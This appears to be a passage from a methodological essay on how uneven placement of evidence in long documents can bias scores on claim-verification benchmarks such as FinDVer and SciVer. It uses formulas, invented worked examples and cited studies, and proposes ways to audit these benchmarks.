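The FEVER results show that such a habit can matter even on a benchmark the model has not been tuned for. None of the retrievers had trained on FEVER queries, yet those that preferred beginnings did far better than the others. But the retrievers were small models that had to reduce each document to a single list of numbers, and their training articles were at most about 1,400 words long. A large language model that reads the pump maker's entire filing can refer back to the marine-division table while it works on the claim. These experiments do not show how much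 its earlier training inclines it towards certain parts of a filing.

Position bias in the search step is also less of a concern for FinDVer because that step ranks individual paragraphs and tables. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) found that current retrieval models give too much weight to the early segments of long documents. A retriever with this bias might overlook the last rows of the marine-division table, but it would not rank the table lower for being 31,000 words into the filing.

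A model can also remember documents from its earlier training. Saito and colleagues trained Llama 2 on short documents, then asked about them without showing the text. When they moved the same fact to different places in the training documents, the model recalled it best when it was in the first sentence. FinDVer's filings are public and date from early 2024, so newer models may have trained on some of them. Such a model might verify a claim about the opening of a filing partly from memory, and its higher accuracy there would look like a reading habit. It is unknown whether this happens with documents as long as annual reports.

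SciVer has no dedicated training set either, but Zhou and colleagues trained models on SciVer claims, and those models could have learned the benchmark's layout. If its evidence clusters in results sections, part of what they learned may be to look there.

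## What does uniform sampling of passages guarantee about a score?

How much a skewed benchmark favors a model depends on the model's position curve and on where the evidence lies. A short formula combines the two.

### The score as a weighted average

Suppose that each claim needs one piece of evidence. Let A(p) be a model's accuracy on claims whose evidence lies at relative position p. Let f(p) be the density of evidence there, so that the area under f between two positions is the share of claims with evidence between them. The expected score weights the accuracy at each position by the share of claims there:

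expected score = ∫ A(p) f(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

If passages are equally likely to come from anywhere in the document, and the evidence stays within them, f(p) equals 1 everywhere. The expected score is then ∫ A(p) dp, the plain average of the position curve. Subtracting this from the first formula gives the effect of a skew:

effect of skew = ∫ A(p) (f(p) − 1) dp

The term f(p) − 1 is positive where the benchmark has more than an even share of evidence and negative where it has less, and it averages zero over the document. A skew therefore doesn't change the score of a model that is equally accurate at every position. It raises the score of a model that tends to be more accurate where there is more evidence, and lowers the score of one that tends to be less accurate there.

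The formula assumes that A(p) stays the same when f(p) changes, but a different way of choosing passages may also change what the claims are about. If annotators write more claims from the notes to the accounts, they may write more claims that need arithmetic, and accuracy in that part of the filing may fall for reasons unrelated to position.

### Two models and an opening-only reader

The numbers in this example are invented. Model X is best at the start of a document and weakest in the third quarter, while model Y is equally accurate everywhere. The opening-only reader is given only the first quarter, and it gets 95 percent of the claims with evidence there right and half of the rest. In the skewed benchmark, 55 percent of the claims have their evidence in the first quarter, 20 in the second, 15 in the third and 10 in the fourth.

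| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Score, skewed evidence | Score, even evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 83.0% | 78.75% |
| Model Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Opening-only reader | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 74.75% | 61.25% |

Model X's score on the skewed benchmark is 0.55 × 90 + 0.20 × 75 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.10 × 80 = 83.0 percent, so it beats Y by three points. When the evidence is spread evenly, X loses by 1.25 points. Yu and colleagues trained some retrievers on beginnings and others evenly, and the ranking of the two groups reversed in much the same way between FEVER and SciFact.

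The opening-only reader loses 13.5 points when the evidence is spread evenly, but still does better than guessing because a quarter of the evidence lies in the part it sees. A reader that saw only the last quarter, with the same 95 percent accuracy there, would also score 61.25 percent on the even benchmark, but only 54.5 percent on the skewed one. Uniform sampling guarantees that equal lengths of a document count equally, so no system gains by favoring one region over another of the same length.

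The size of a known skew also limits how much it can change a score. Spreading the evidence evenly in this example would mean moving 30 percent of the claims out of the first quarter. Moving a claim changes its expected result by at most the gap between the model's best and worst quarters, which is 20 points for X. The skew therefore adds at most 0.30 × 20 = 6 points to X's score, and it actually adds 4.25. For the opening-only reader, the limit is 0.30 × 45 = 13.5 points, which is exactly what it loses when the evidence is spread evenly. If a benchmark published a histogram of evidence positions, readers could calculate this limit for any model whose position curve they knew.

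Changing the weights of test items can reverse real rankings too, at least when the models are close. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tried 100,000 random sets of weights on several benchmarks. About half of them reversed the top two models on ANLI, which tests whether one text follows from another, but almost none did on a news-summary benchmark. The weights were unrelated to position, so the experiment shows only how easily reweighting can reverse a narrow lead.

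### A fair average can hide a weak middle

Even with uniform sampling, model X's score doesn't show that X is less accurate in the third quarter of a document. X would be wrong on 30 percent of claims from that quarter, compared with about 21 percent for a model with the same score and equal accuracy throughout.

Researchers often find such differences when they break scores down by subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) took 15 openly available models and compared pairs whose overall accuracy was within five points. The median pair differed by 1.24 points overall, but by an average of 4.70 points within each subject.

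Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) point out in *The Flaw of Averages* that balancing the parts of a benchmark does not solve this problem. They propose also reporting harmony, a number from 0 to 1 that is high when a model's results in most parts of a benchmark are close to its average. For the four quarters above, harmony is 1 for model Y and about 0.81 for model X. Harmony is useful for benchmarks with many overlapping topics, but it does not show which part is weak, or by how much. With only four quarters, printing the four accuracies is simpler and more informative.

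### When a claim needs several pieces of evidence

Many claims need more than one piece of evidence; the average in FinDVer ranges from 2.2 to 3.8 across its three subsets, according to the proceedings paper by Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a claim needs three pieces, each equally likely to be anywhere in the document and independent of the others. The chance that all three lie beyond position t is (1 − t)³, so the average position of the earliest piece is

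∫ (1 − t)³ dt = 1/4, from t = 0 to t = 1

By symmetry, the last of the three pieces is, on average, three quarters of the way through the document. The chance that at least one piece is in the first quarter is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. The chance that all three are in that quarter is 0.25³, or 1.6 percent.

These figures matter because supporting a claim and refuting it can require different amounts of evidence. Suppose someone claims that the pump maker raised its marine spending, cut its workforce and settled a lawsuit. A reader must check all three parts to confirm the claim, but finding one false part is enough to refute it. Under FinDVer's prompt, models should likewise answer "refuted" if a claim "contradicts or partially contradicts the document".

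An opening-only reader can take advantage of the difference by answering "entailed" unless it finds a contradiction. Suppose that it makes no mistakes in the first quarter and that half the claims are refuted. It gets every entailed claim right without confirming it. How many refuted claims it catches depends on how the annotator made them false:

| Kind of claim | Reader sees enough to refute | Reader sees enough to support | Overall accuracy |
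|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts, all false when refuted | 58% | 1.6% | 79% |
| Three parts, one false when refuted | 25% | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| One calculation from three numbers | 1.6% | 1.6% | 51% |

The first row is the most worrying, because a reader that ignores three quarters of each document still scores 79 percent even though the evidence is spread evenly. It is probably the least common case, since an annotator who alters a true claim has little reason to change every part. In the second row, the reader does no better than it would on claims with a single piece of evidence. Calculations give it almost no advantage, because it needs all three numbers to reach either answer. FinDVer's claim about net interest expense is a calculation, though it needs only two numbers.

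In real documents, the locations of related evidence are rarely independent. A table is often next to the paragraph that explains it, for example. If all three pieces were in one short passage, the chance of seeing any of them and the chance of seeing all of them would both be about 25 percent. Most claims probably fall between this case and full independence.

The histogram is also harder to interpret when a claim relies on several pieces of evidence. If each piece is equally likely to be anywhere in the document, the average position of three pieces still falls in the middle third two times out of three. A histogram of these averages would show a cluster in the middle even though the evidence was evenly spread, so a benchmark's makers should plot each piece separately.

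### Weak regions can count for more

The score formula also needs changing, because a model's accuracy on a claim now depends on several positions at once. In the worst case, it equals the model's accuracy at the worst-placed piece of evidence. If each claim has three independently sampled pieces, 58 percent of claims have at least one in the third quarter, and Model X would have 70 percent accuracy on those claims. Its score would fall from 78.75 to 72.9 percent, while Y would stay at 80.

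Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested for such an effect with questions that need two documents, placed among 16 irrelevant ones. The small model Ministral-8B answered 29.71 percent correctly when both documents were in the first third of the input and 18.67 percent when both were in the middle third. With one document in each, it scored 21.54 percent, below the average of 24.19. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Effect" and describe performance as collapsing to the level of the worst-placed evidence. The effect seems milder than that, since 21.54 is about halfway between the weaker result and the average. If model X showed the same pattern, it would score about 76 percent.

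The effect may also be smaller in models that reason at length before answering. When Qwen3-8B reasoned this way, it performed about as well as when it was given only the two relevant documents.

Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the two documents mattered little as long as both were in the same third of the input, whereas *DocScope* found that distant evidence made questions harder. The two results are compatible because documents in the same third of an 18-document input are never far apart. Together, they mean that a curve plotting scores against a single position cannot fully describe how a model handles these claims.

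### Simple random or stratified sampling

Uniform sampling spreads the evidence evenly across document positions only on average. In a benchmark of 600 claims with one piece of evidence each, the expected number in each quarter of the documents is 150, but the actual number in any one quarter will usually fall between about 129 and 171. Stratified sampling avoids this variation by dividing each document into sections and drawing a fixed number of passages from each.

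*Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020), a tutorial, explains that stratified sampling estimates an average more precisely than simple random sampling, unless every section has the same average. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to testing a fixed model. A model's results vary both within sections and between them. If each section supplies test items in proportion to its size, the variation between sections no longer adds to the uncertainty of the score.

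Stratifying would make overall scores only slightly more precise. About 3 percent of the variation in model X's results comes from differences between quarters, and the rest comes from whether X gets individual claims right. With 600 claims, stratifying would reduce the standard error of X's score from 1.67 to 1.64 percentage points. For an opening-only reader, whose accuracy varies much more by quarter, the standard error would fall from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

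Chance unevenness in a simple random draw would typically move X's score by about 0.3 points, compared with the 4.25 points X gained from the skew. FinDVer and SciVer are therefore large enough for simple random sampling to work well, provided every part of a document has an equal chance of being drawn.

Stratifying is more useful for comparing positions, because it guarantees a minimum number of claims from each part of the document. FinDVer has about four claims per filing. If each claim came from one passage, FinDVer's makers could have drawn one passage from each quarter of every filing, so that difficult filings would count equally in every quarter. Four independent random draws cover all four quarters only 9 percent of the time.

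Weighting the claims can also correct a skewed benchmark after it is built, if its makers recorded where the evidence lies. In the invented example, each claim from the first quarter would get a weight of 25/55, or about 0.45, and each claim from the last quarter a weight of 25/10, or 2.5. Model X's expected score would return to 78.75 percent. But with 600 claims, the score's standard error would rise to about 2.1 points, because only 60 claims would come from the last quarter. Weighting cannot correct for parts of a document that supply no claims, such as the appendices removed from SciVer's papers.

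### Should the evidence be even?

If real users' claims were spread 55/20/15/10 over the quarters of a document, model X would be the better choice for them, and its score of 83 percent would more accurately predict how often it would be right. A benchmark with claims spread evenly over the quarters would lead them to choose model Y.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a similar mismatch in a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They compared 1,851 questions that an AI tool had generated from the faculty's web pages and documents with 322 questions collected from students. The generated questions drew on 165 sources. The students' questions drew on only 53, and a quarter of those that could be matched to a source were about the academic calendar. (About half could not be matched to any single source.)

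When demand is this concentrated, a realistic benchmark can reward a system for ignoring the question, a shortcut that even sampling is meant to prevent. Always returning the five most requested pages would include the right one for 54.5 percent of the students' matched questions, compared with 23.3 percent of the generated ones. The best search system that Kucia and Gawlik tested also scored 54.5 percent on the students' questions.

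The choice of questions also affected which search system looked best. A system that combined keyword matching with matching by meaning found the right source for 89.6 percent of the generated questions, against 84.9 percent for matching by meaning alone. On the students' questions, the combined system scored 52.7 percent and matching by meaning alone scored 54.5 percent. That difference is only three questions out of 165, so it is weak evidence that the simpler system is better. But it suggests that the combined system, which took 1.7 times as long per question, had lost its advantage. The students' questions were also less than half as long on average, which probably hurt keyword matching, so the change cannot be attributed to their concentration on a few pages.

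This study concerns which documents people ask about, but some of the skew within documents also seems to reflect what people look for. The questions in MS MARCO come from Bing's search logs, and Boytsov and colleagues found that most of the relevant passages are near the start of the document. *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this was because annotators stopped reading early. The researchers cut 1,990 relevant documents into snippets of up to 130 words and showed them to 87 students in random order. Snippets from early in the documents were still more likely to be relevant, so reading order does not fully explain the skew.

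Hofstätter and colleagues nevertheless describe the skew as not very strong, with a good deal of relevant text in later parts. That seems at odds with the 84 percent that Boytsov and colleagues report for the first 477 tokens in the same annotations, possibly because short documents have no later parts. This raises the share of relevant text near the start without making early snippets any more likely to be relevant. The questions were general web searches, and people checking claims about a company's accounts may look in different places.

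How evidence should be spread across a filing depends on what the score is for. An even spread suits testing whether a model can use the whole filing, and a realistic spread suits predicting how often users will get a correct answer. FinDVer mixes the two approaches. Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to write claims typical of real financial analysis but drew the passages at random, so the locations of the evidence are not meant to be realistic.

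Someone who knows a model's accuracy in each part of a document can calculate both kinds of score by changing the weights. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* did something similar with subjects and skills. When it selected test questions to suit a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B replaced the larger Qwen3-Next-80B as the best model. But a forecast weighted towards common questions gives little weight to rare ones, which may matter most in a company filing. If most investors ask about revenue and only a few check the notes for a lawsuit, a model that misses the lawsuit will still get a high score.

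## What can make the evidence uneven again after a random draw?

A random draw determines which passages annotators see, but a benchmark contains only the claims they finish and keep. If some parts of a document yield usable claims more often than others, the evidence can still be concentrated in those parts.

### From drawn passages to accepted claims

Let u(p) be the density of the draw at relative position p, and let a(p) be the chance that a passage drawn there leads to an accepted claim. The density of evidence in the finished benchmark is proportional to the product of the two:

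f(p) ∝ u(p) · a(p)

Dividing by the total of u(p) · a(p) over the whole document turns the products into shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a benchmark's makers draw 1,600 passages evenly from a set of filings, and each accepted claim rests on one passage. The acceptance rates here are invented:

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages drawn | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
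| Chance of an accepted claim | 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Accepted claims | 240 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| Share of the benchmark | 40% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20% |

The first quarter supplies three times as many claims as the third. Model X, which is best at the start of a document, would score 81.3 percent, up from 78.75 percent on evenly spread evidence. It would again beat model Y, which scores 80 percent in every part of the document. The opening-only reader's score would rise from 61.25 to 68 percent.

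Only the ratios between the acceptance rates affect the spread of evidence. Halving all four rates would double the work but leave the spread unchanged. High rates also limit how uneven the spread can get. If at least 90 percent of passages in every part of the document lead to accepted claims, no part can exceed its fair share by more than about 11 percent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

When an annotator gives up on a passage, the spread of claims depends largely on where the replacement comes from. Drawing replacements from anywhere in the document produces the uneven spread in the table. If each replacement has to come from the same quarter as the rejected passage, the benchmark's makers can keep drawing until every quarter has 150 claims. At these acceptance rates, that would take 1,875 draws instead of 1,600, an increase of only 275. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report whether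 annotators could reject a draw.

### Which passages the draw can reach

The unit of sampling affects u(p). Giving every paragraph the same chance of being drawn favors regions with many short paragraphs, such as the notes to the pump maker's accounts.

Drawing stretches of a fixed length avoids this problem but creates a smaller one at the edges. Suppose the software picks a random starting point in the 40,000-word filing and shows the annotator the next 2,000 words. A word in the middle can appear in 2,000 stretches, but the first word can appear in only one. If annotators use all parts of a stretch equally, the first 2,000 words make up 5 percent of the filing but supply only about 2.6 percent of the evidence. The same is true of the last 2,000. Cutting the filing into 20 fixed blocks and drawing one at random would solve this.

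Removing sections before the draw sets u(p) to zero at their positions, as with the appendices of SciVer's papers. If the last third of a paper is removed, an even draw from the rest gives each remaining part 1.5 times the share it would have had if the full published paper were used.

### What annotators do with the passages

Annotators who see several passages at once can choose among them. Suppose an annotator sees three passages, drawn evenly and independently, and always writes about the one nearest the front of the document. A passage at position p then becomes evidence only if the other two lie further back, which has a probability of (1 − p)². The density of evidence is

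f(p) = 3(1 − p)²

Always taking the earliest passage puts 58 percent of the evidence in the first quarter of the document and less than 2 percent in the last. The skew is stronger than in the deliberately skewed benchmark of the previous section, which had 55 percent in the first quarter. If the annotator took the earliest passage only half the time and otherwise chose at random, the first quarter would still have 41 percent and the last 13 percent.

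FinDVer and SciVer both leave room for such choices. FinDVer does not specify whether a claim had to use all the passages shown. SciVer required a claim to use only one of the three charts or tables shown, and some papers may have had few others to draw. It excluded papers with fewer than two tables or two charts, so a paper with two of each could qualify. If three of those four items were drawn at random, an annotator who always used the earliest one shown would use the paper's first chart or table 75 percent of the time. To prevent this, the software could pick one of the displayed items at random and require the claim to depend on it.

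The instructions for writing claims can also make a(p) uneven. Zhao and colleagues asked for claims representative of practical financial analysis, and each claim had to suit its subset. A page of standard legal warnings offers little material for a realistic claim, and a claim that requires calculation needs a page with numbers. The spread of evidence may therefore differ between the numerical reasoning subset and the other two. In SciVer, a claim had to have practical significance for understanding the literature, and the text alone could not be enough to verify it. Annotators may have found this easier with a table of main results than with a table of training settings. Such rules probably improve the claims, but neither paper measures their effect on where the evidence lies.

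Annotators on both projects also searched the rest of the document for further evidence. If s is the share of evidence pieces that come from drawn passages, and g(p) is the density of the pieces found by searching, the density of all the recorded evidence is

s · f(p) + (1 − s) · g(p)

With one drawn piece out of an average of 2.6 per claim, s would be 0.38 in SciVer. Suppose the draw was perfectly even, but 55 percent of the pieces found by searching were in the first quarter of the paper. That quarter would then hold about 44 percent of all the evidence (0.38 × 25 + 0.62 × 55). Some of this skew could be legitimate, since a claim about a results table may depend on a definition near the start of the paper. But some could come from annotators who searched the opening pages more carefully than the rest.

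### Revising claims or throwing them out

Validators revised 347 FinDVer claims, which is 16.5 percent of the 2,100 in the conference paper, or 14.5 percent of the 2,400 in the preprint by Zhao and colleagues. In SciVer, they revised 232 of 3,000 claims, or 7.7 percent. Revision could have changed the position of the evidence for at most these shares of the claims. Even if the evidence for every revised FinDVer claim had moved from model X's worst quarter of the document to its best, X's score would have risen by only 0.165 × 20 = 3.3 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because correcting a label or a spelling mistake doesn't move the evidence.

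Discarding claims is riskier, because a filter can remove far more from one part of a document than from another. For instance, after Yu and colleagues filtered their search queries, 70 percent of the remaining ones were aimed at the beginnings of articles. The papers by Zhao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues describe how validators revised faulty claims but do not mention discarding any.

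### Relevance judgments in random order

No experiment has measured a(p) for claim writing, but one study comes close. Hofstätter and colleagues had students judge snippets of web documents in random order. Their dataset, FiRA, covers 43 search queries and includes only documents that expert judges had rated as highly relevant or better. The students saw one snippet of up to 130 words at a time, graded how well it answered the query and marked the words that answered it. At least three students judged each snippet. In the combined judgments, 18 percent of snippets contained at least a partial answer.

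Early snippets were still relevant more often. Because the order was random, this difference must come from the documents and queries rather than from judges who stop reading early. The experiment made u(p) flat over the snippets, so the share of relevant snippets at each position directly measures a(p) for web search.

In a second test, Hofstätter and colleagues looked for the same habit within snippets. In the question-answering data from which MS MARCO's documents come, answer words tend to appear early in the passage. The researchers suspected that annotators of that data had dismissed passages too soon when the opening contained no answer, so they swapped the two halves of a snippet about half the time before showing it to a student. The students did not favor the beginning of either version.

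The students did mark fewer words in the first and last tenth of each snippet. When the halves were swapped, this dip moved to the words around the cut, which were now at the edges of the display. So the dip came from how the snippets were presented, and Hofstätter and colleagues suggest that the students lacked the surrounding context. Annotators who write claims may avoid the edges of a passage for the same reason, though this would hardly affect how the evidence is spread over a 40,000-word filing.

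### How large is the skew in FiRA?

Hofstätter and colleagues call this skew not very strong, but Boytsov and colleagues report that 83.8 percent of relevant passages begin in the first 477 tokens of the document and another 9.9 percent in the next 477.

Short documents explain only part of this. The median document has 1,171 words, and its first 477 tokens cover about 360 of them, or 31 percent. If every document had the same number of relevant passages, spread evenly over its length, only about 65 percent of those passages would begin in the first 477 tokens, even if all the documents below the median fitted entirely within that limit.

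However, the 83.8 percent figure probably covers only some of the relevant snippets. At most about four snippets per document begin within the first 477 tokens. If these early snippets included 83.8 percent of all the relevant ones, at least 46 percent of the early snippets would be relevant, compared with about 4 percent of later snippets. Hofstätter and colleagues are unlikely to have called such a difference "not very strongly skewed". Boytsov and colleagues may have counted only one relevant passage per document, in which case their figure overstates the skew of relevant text as a whole.

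Two features of FiRA could make the skew look larger than it is. First, Hofstätter and colleagues used at most 30 snippets from each document, which left out the later parts of the longest ones. The documents average 3,039 words, but the snippets cover at most about 1,580 words per document, so the students never saw roughly half of the text. Second, the expert judges who had selected the documents worked with whole documents. If they sometimes missed late answers, documents with late answers would be underrepresented, and showing snippets in random order cannot correct for that.

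FiRA shows that document layout can skew where evidence appears even when annotators' reading habits play no part. The skew is probably weaker in FinDVer, because its annotators had more freedom. FiRA's students had to decide whether a snippet answered an existing question, and most snippets did not. A FinDVer annotator given two pages from the pump maker's notes can write a claim about whatever they contain.

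### Checking positions after the questions are written

To build PosIR, the search benchmark presented in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, an entire document and told it to write questions about the first, middle or final third, chosen at random. They did not rely on this random choice of position.

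The model did not always follow its instructions, so Zeng and colleagues used a separate prompt to have it copy out the exact text, or span, that answered each question. They discarded questions with no clear span or more than one candidate, and recorded the character positions of the remaining spans.

They then checked that each question depended on its span. Two ranking models scored the document's relevance to the question with the span and again without it. They kept a question only if both models scored the shortened document lower. DeepSeek-V3.1 also had to rate the full document at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and rate the shortened one lower than the full one. This second check was necessary because deleting text can lower a relevance score just by making the document less coherent. An annotator reviewed 500 of the English questions and found that 490 of the spans contained the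 whole answer and nothing extra.

Zeng and colleagues made their 20-bin histogram of span positions after all this filtering, so it shows f(p) itself, including any unevenness the filters introduced. For example, discarding questions with several possible spans could remove many questions about facts that a document's opening summary repeats.

They found a broad spread but reported no statistical test of how even it is. With so many questions, a test would not add much. If the 42,015 English questions were evenly spread, each bin would have about 2,100, and chance would usually move a bin by no more than about 90. Differences of 5 percent between bins would therefore be statistically significant but would barely affect a model's score. It would be more useful to know how far the fullest and emptiest bins are from 2,100.

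Another option is to balance the benchmark after the questions are finished. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), a study of position bias in search models, used GPT-4o-mini to write questions about chunks of web passages of 500 to 1,024 words. The researchers labeled each question by the third of the passage that contained its chunk, then sampled about 3,300 questions for each third. This makes the counts equal whatever the acceptance rates were, as long as every third has enough questions.

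The labels in that study are coarse, though. A chunk that crossed a boundary got both labels, and the three samples together contained only 6,620 different questions instead of 9,900, which suggests that about half of the questions counted toward two different thirds. Recording exact spans, as Zeng and colleagues did, avoids this.

### How to audit FinDVer

FinDVer's recorded evidence would allow the same kind of check, but neither version of the paper includes one. Brief searches for the dataset found no audit by anyone else.

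Outside auditors would have to use testmini, which has 600 claims in the conference version and 700 in the preprint. Zhao and colleagues withhold the answers and related annotations for the larger test set to keep them out of models' training data. But they divided the claims between the two sets at random, so a finding about testmini should also hold for the larger set.

The auditor would first convert the evidence indices into relative positions, because the 300th of 600 paragraphs may be well before or after the middle of the document. If testmini matches the averages for the whole benchmark, its 600 claims have about 1,760 pieces of evidence (about 1,140 paragraphs and 620 tables). An even spread would put about 176 pieces in each bin of a ten-bin histogram.

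A chi-square test can show whether the departures from an even spread are larger than chance would produce. It adds up the following quantity over all the bins:

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The test assumes that the pieces are independent, but a table and the paragraph that explains it are often side by side. Picking one piece at random from each claim reduces this problem and leaves 600 pieces, or an expected 150 per quarter of the filings.

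The invented benchmark at the start of this section had 240, 160, 80 and 120 claims in the four quarters, which gives a chi-square total of 93.3. With four bins, any total above 7.8 is significant at the 5 percent level, so the test would easily detect that skew. Counts of 168, 150, 144 and 138 give a total of only 3.4, so the test would miss their slight lean toward the front. But a lean of that size would raise model X's score by only 0.4 points, so Testmini is large enough to reveal a skew that matters.

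The auditor should plot table and paragraph evidence separately, because opposite skews in the two could cancel out and make the overall spread look even. Between 66 and 71 percent of the claims in each subset have table evidence. The auditor should also compare the positions of this evidence with the positions of all the tables in the filings, which average 79 tables each. For example, if half of all tables were in the notes to the accounts, finding half of the table evidence there would reflect the layout of the filings. Finding 70 percent there would mean that either the draw or the annotators favored those tables. A record of the passages drawn would show which, but Zhao and colleagues mention recording only the evidence.

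The audit's accuracy would depend on how complete the evidence lists are. When two evaluators rated the completeness of the evidence for 100 testmini claims, 85 percent of the claims scored at least 4 out of 5, so some lists probably have gaps. If annotators missed evidence more often late in a filing, the histogram would make the evidence look more concentrated near the front than it is.

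## Can a claim be settled without reading the sampled passage?

The position of the evidence matters only if a model has to use that evidence. A model could label the marine-division claim correctly without reading the table in the notes if another part of the filing gave the same figures, if it already knew them, or if the claim's wording revealed the label. The benchmark would still record a relative position of 0.775, even though the model didn't need to read the passage at that position.

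### The same fact in several places

Annual reports state some facts more than once. The pump maker may state its revenue in a summary near the front, in management's discussion of the year and in the accounts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG, two benchmarks of questions about long documents with charts and tables.

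Each answer is split into the separate facts it needs. For example, an answer that spending rose 18 percent needs the spending figures for both years. A copy is any place outside the benchmark's listed locations that establishes one of these facts on its own. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, while a loose copy supports the same conclusion less precisely, for example by saying "about a third" instead of 33 percent. A pointer such as "see page 16" does not count as a copy.

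The language model Claude did the labeling by searching each document for matching text and numbers and reading the results in context. For 30 of the 154 questions (19.5 percent) in the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, the document contained a strict copy of a fact needed for the answer. Copies were rare when the evidence was a single figure (4 percent), more common when it was text, a table or a chart (18 to 24 percent), and most common when it covered two pages (29 percent).

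Financial reports had copies for 14 of 26 questions (54 percent), the highest rate of any document type. That count includes an earlier pilot sample in which copies were about twice as common overall, but the rate is nearly the same in the main sample alone, at 9 of 17. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 35 to 70 percent.

Two people then checked 30 questions from each benchmark without seeing Claude's labels. For MMLongBench-Doc, they confirmed all 15 questions that Claude had labeled as having copies, and both found copies in 2 of the 15 it had labeled as having none. If Claude missed copies at that rate throughout, the share of questions with copies would be

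0.195 + 0.805 × 2/15 ≈ 0.30

A miss rate estimated from 15 questions is very uncertain. Yuan and colleagues put it between 4 and 38 percent, so the corrected share could be anywhere from about 22 to 50 percent.

Scoring that accepts only the listed location counts copies found elsewhere as mistakes. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, the keyword search method BM25 ranked a listed page first 19.6 percent of the time. Accepting copies raised this to 43.5 percent. Over all 208 questions in the two samples, accepting copies raised the four search methods' scores by only 3 to 5 points.

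Giving credit for copies also changed citation scores. On MMDocRAG, which scores the passages a system cites, it reversed 11.4 percent of the pairwise rankings among the 65 stronger systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to cite many passages per question, fell from 9th place to 19th. The original score rewarded systems for citing the same fact in several listed places.

FinDVer and SciVer score the label, so a model that relies on a copy of the evidence elsewhere in the document still gets credit for a correct answer, but its accuracy no longer depends on the recorded position. Yuan and colleagues showed this by covering the listed location with a gray box in six-page inputs that also contained a copy. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, still got 30 of the 32 questions right that it had answered correctly before. When they covered the known copies as well, it got 17 right, some of them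 because the value was still visible in a picture.

Copies can therefore hide a model's weakness in one part of a document. Model X, from the earlier example, verifies 90 percent of claims with evidence in the first quarter of a document and 70 percent of those with evidence in the third quarter. If half of the third-quarter claims also had a copy of their evidence in the first quarter, and X verified those claims at the first-quarter rate, its measured accuracy for the third quarter would be 80 percent, and the gap would appear to be 10 points instead of 20.

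Repeated evidence would also help a reader that sees only the first quarter of the document. Suppose the recorded evidence is spread evenly, but a quarter of the claims with evidence beyond the first quarter also have a copy within it. The reader would then have evidence for about 44 percent of the claims instead of 25 percent, and its score would rise from 61.25 to 69.7 percent. A histogram of the recorded positions would not reveal this, because it would still be flat.

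FinDVer's evidence lists reduce this risk somewhat, since they cover the whole filing and evaluators rated most of them as complete or nearly so. But Zhao and colleagues asked validators to make sure the evidence was "complete enough to verify" the claim, and a list can meet that standard without including every copy. They also describe a single list per claim, which does not show whether two entries are both necessary or either is enough.

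Finding the missing copies would take some reading, because a figure such as "41%" often reappears with a different meaning. When Yuan and colleagues searched for pages with the same numbers or phrases, they found 88 percent of the pages known to contain copies, but those made up only a quarter of the pages the search returned.

A benchmark could instead drop any claim that can still be settled after its listed evidence is removed, but this would change what the benchmark covers. DocAttriBench selects questions in a similar way. Among the questions Yuan and colleagues could compare, it kept 68 percent of those without copies of the evidence elsewhere in the document and 37 percent of those with copies. In a company filing, the repeated facts are often the important ones, such as revenue and profit.

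### What the model already knows

A model may also know the answer from its training. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five openly available models whether claims were true, first showing them only the claim, then adding only the relevant evidence. The claims came from HoVer and FEVEROUS, which are based on Wikipedia, and ClimateFEVER, which contains claims about the climate. The last column estimates the score for always giving the more common answer, calculated from the models' results on each label.

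| Dataset | Claim only | With evidence | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 53–64% | 61–65% | 50–60% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% | about 53% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% | about 72% |

ClimateFEVER has the highest claim-only scores, but much of that comes from its uneven labels. The clearest result is on FEVEROUS, where the models scored about ten points above a constant answer when given no evidence, and another 14 to 20 points higher when given the evidence. On HoVer, the evidence raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 64 to 65 percent, so its score there is a poor measure of whether it used the evidence.

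Stronger models can label far more claims correctly without evidence when those claims have attracted public attention. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection from fact-checking websites. It labeled 51 correctly from the claim alone, 55 with evidence collected by people, and only 24 with passages from a simple keyword search. One of the four labels was for insufficient evidence, a reasonable answer when a search returns the wrong passages.

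Few people have written about the pump maker's marine division, so a model is less likely to know the answer. Yuan and colleagues' masking experiment is a closer comparison, because its questions are about details of particular documents. Without the document, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8.9 percent correctly, and three smaller models answered at most 0.6 percent. A model that knew the answer to 8.9 percent of FinDVer's claims and guessed the rest would score about 54.5 percent, only 4.5 points above guessing.

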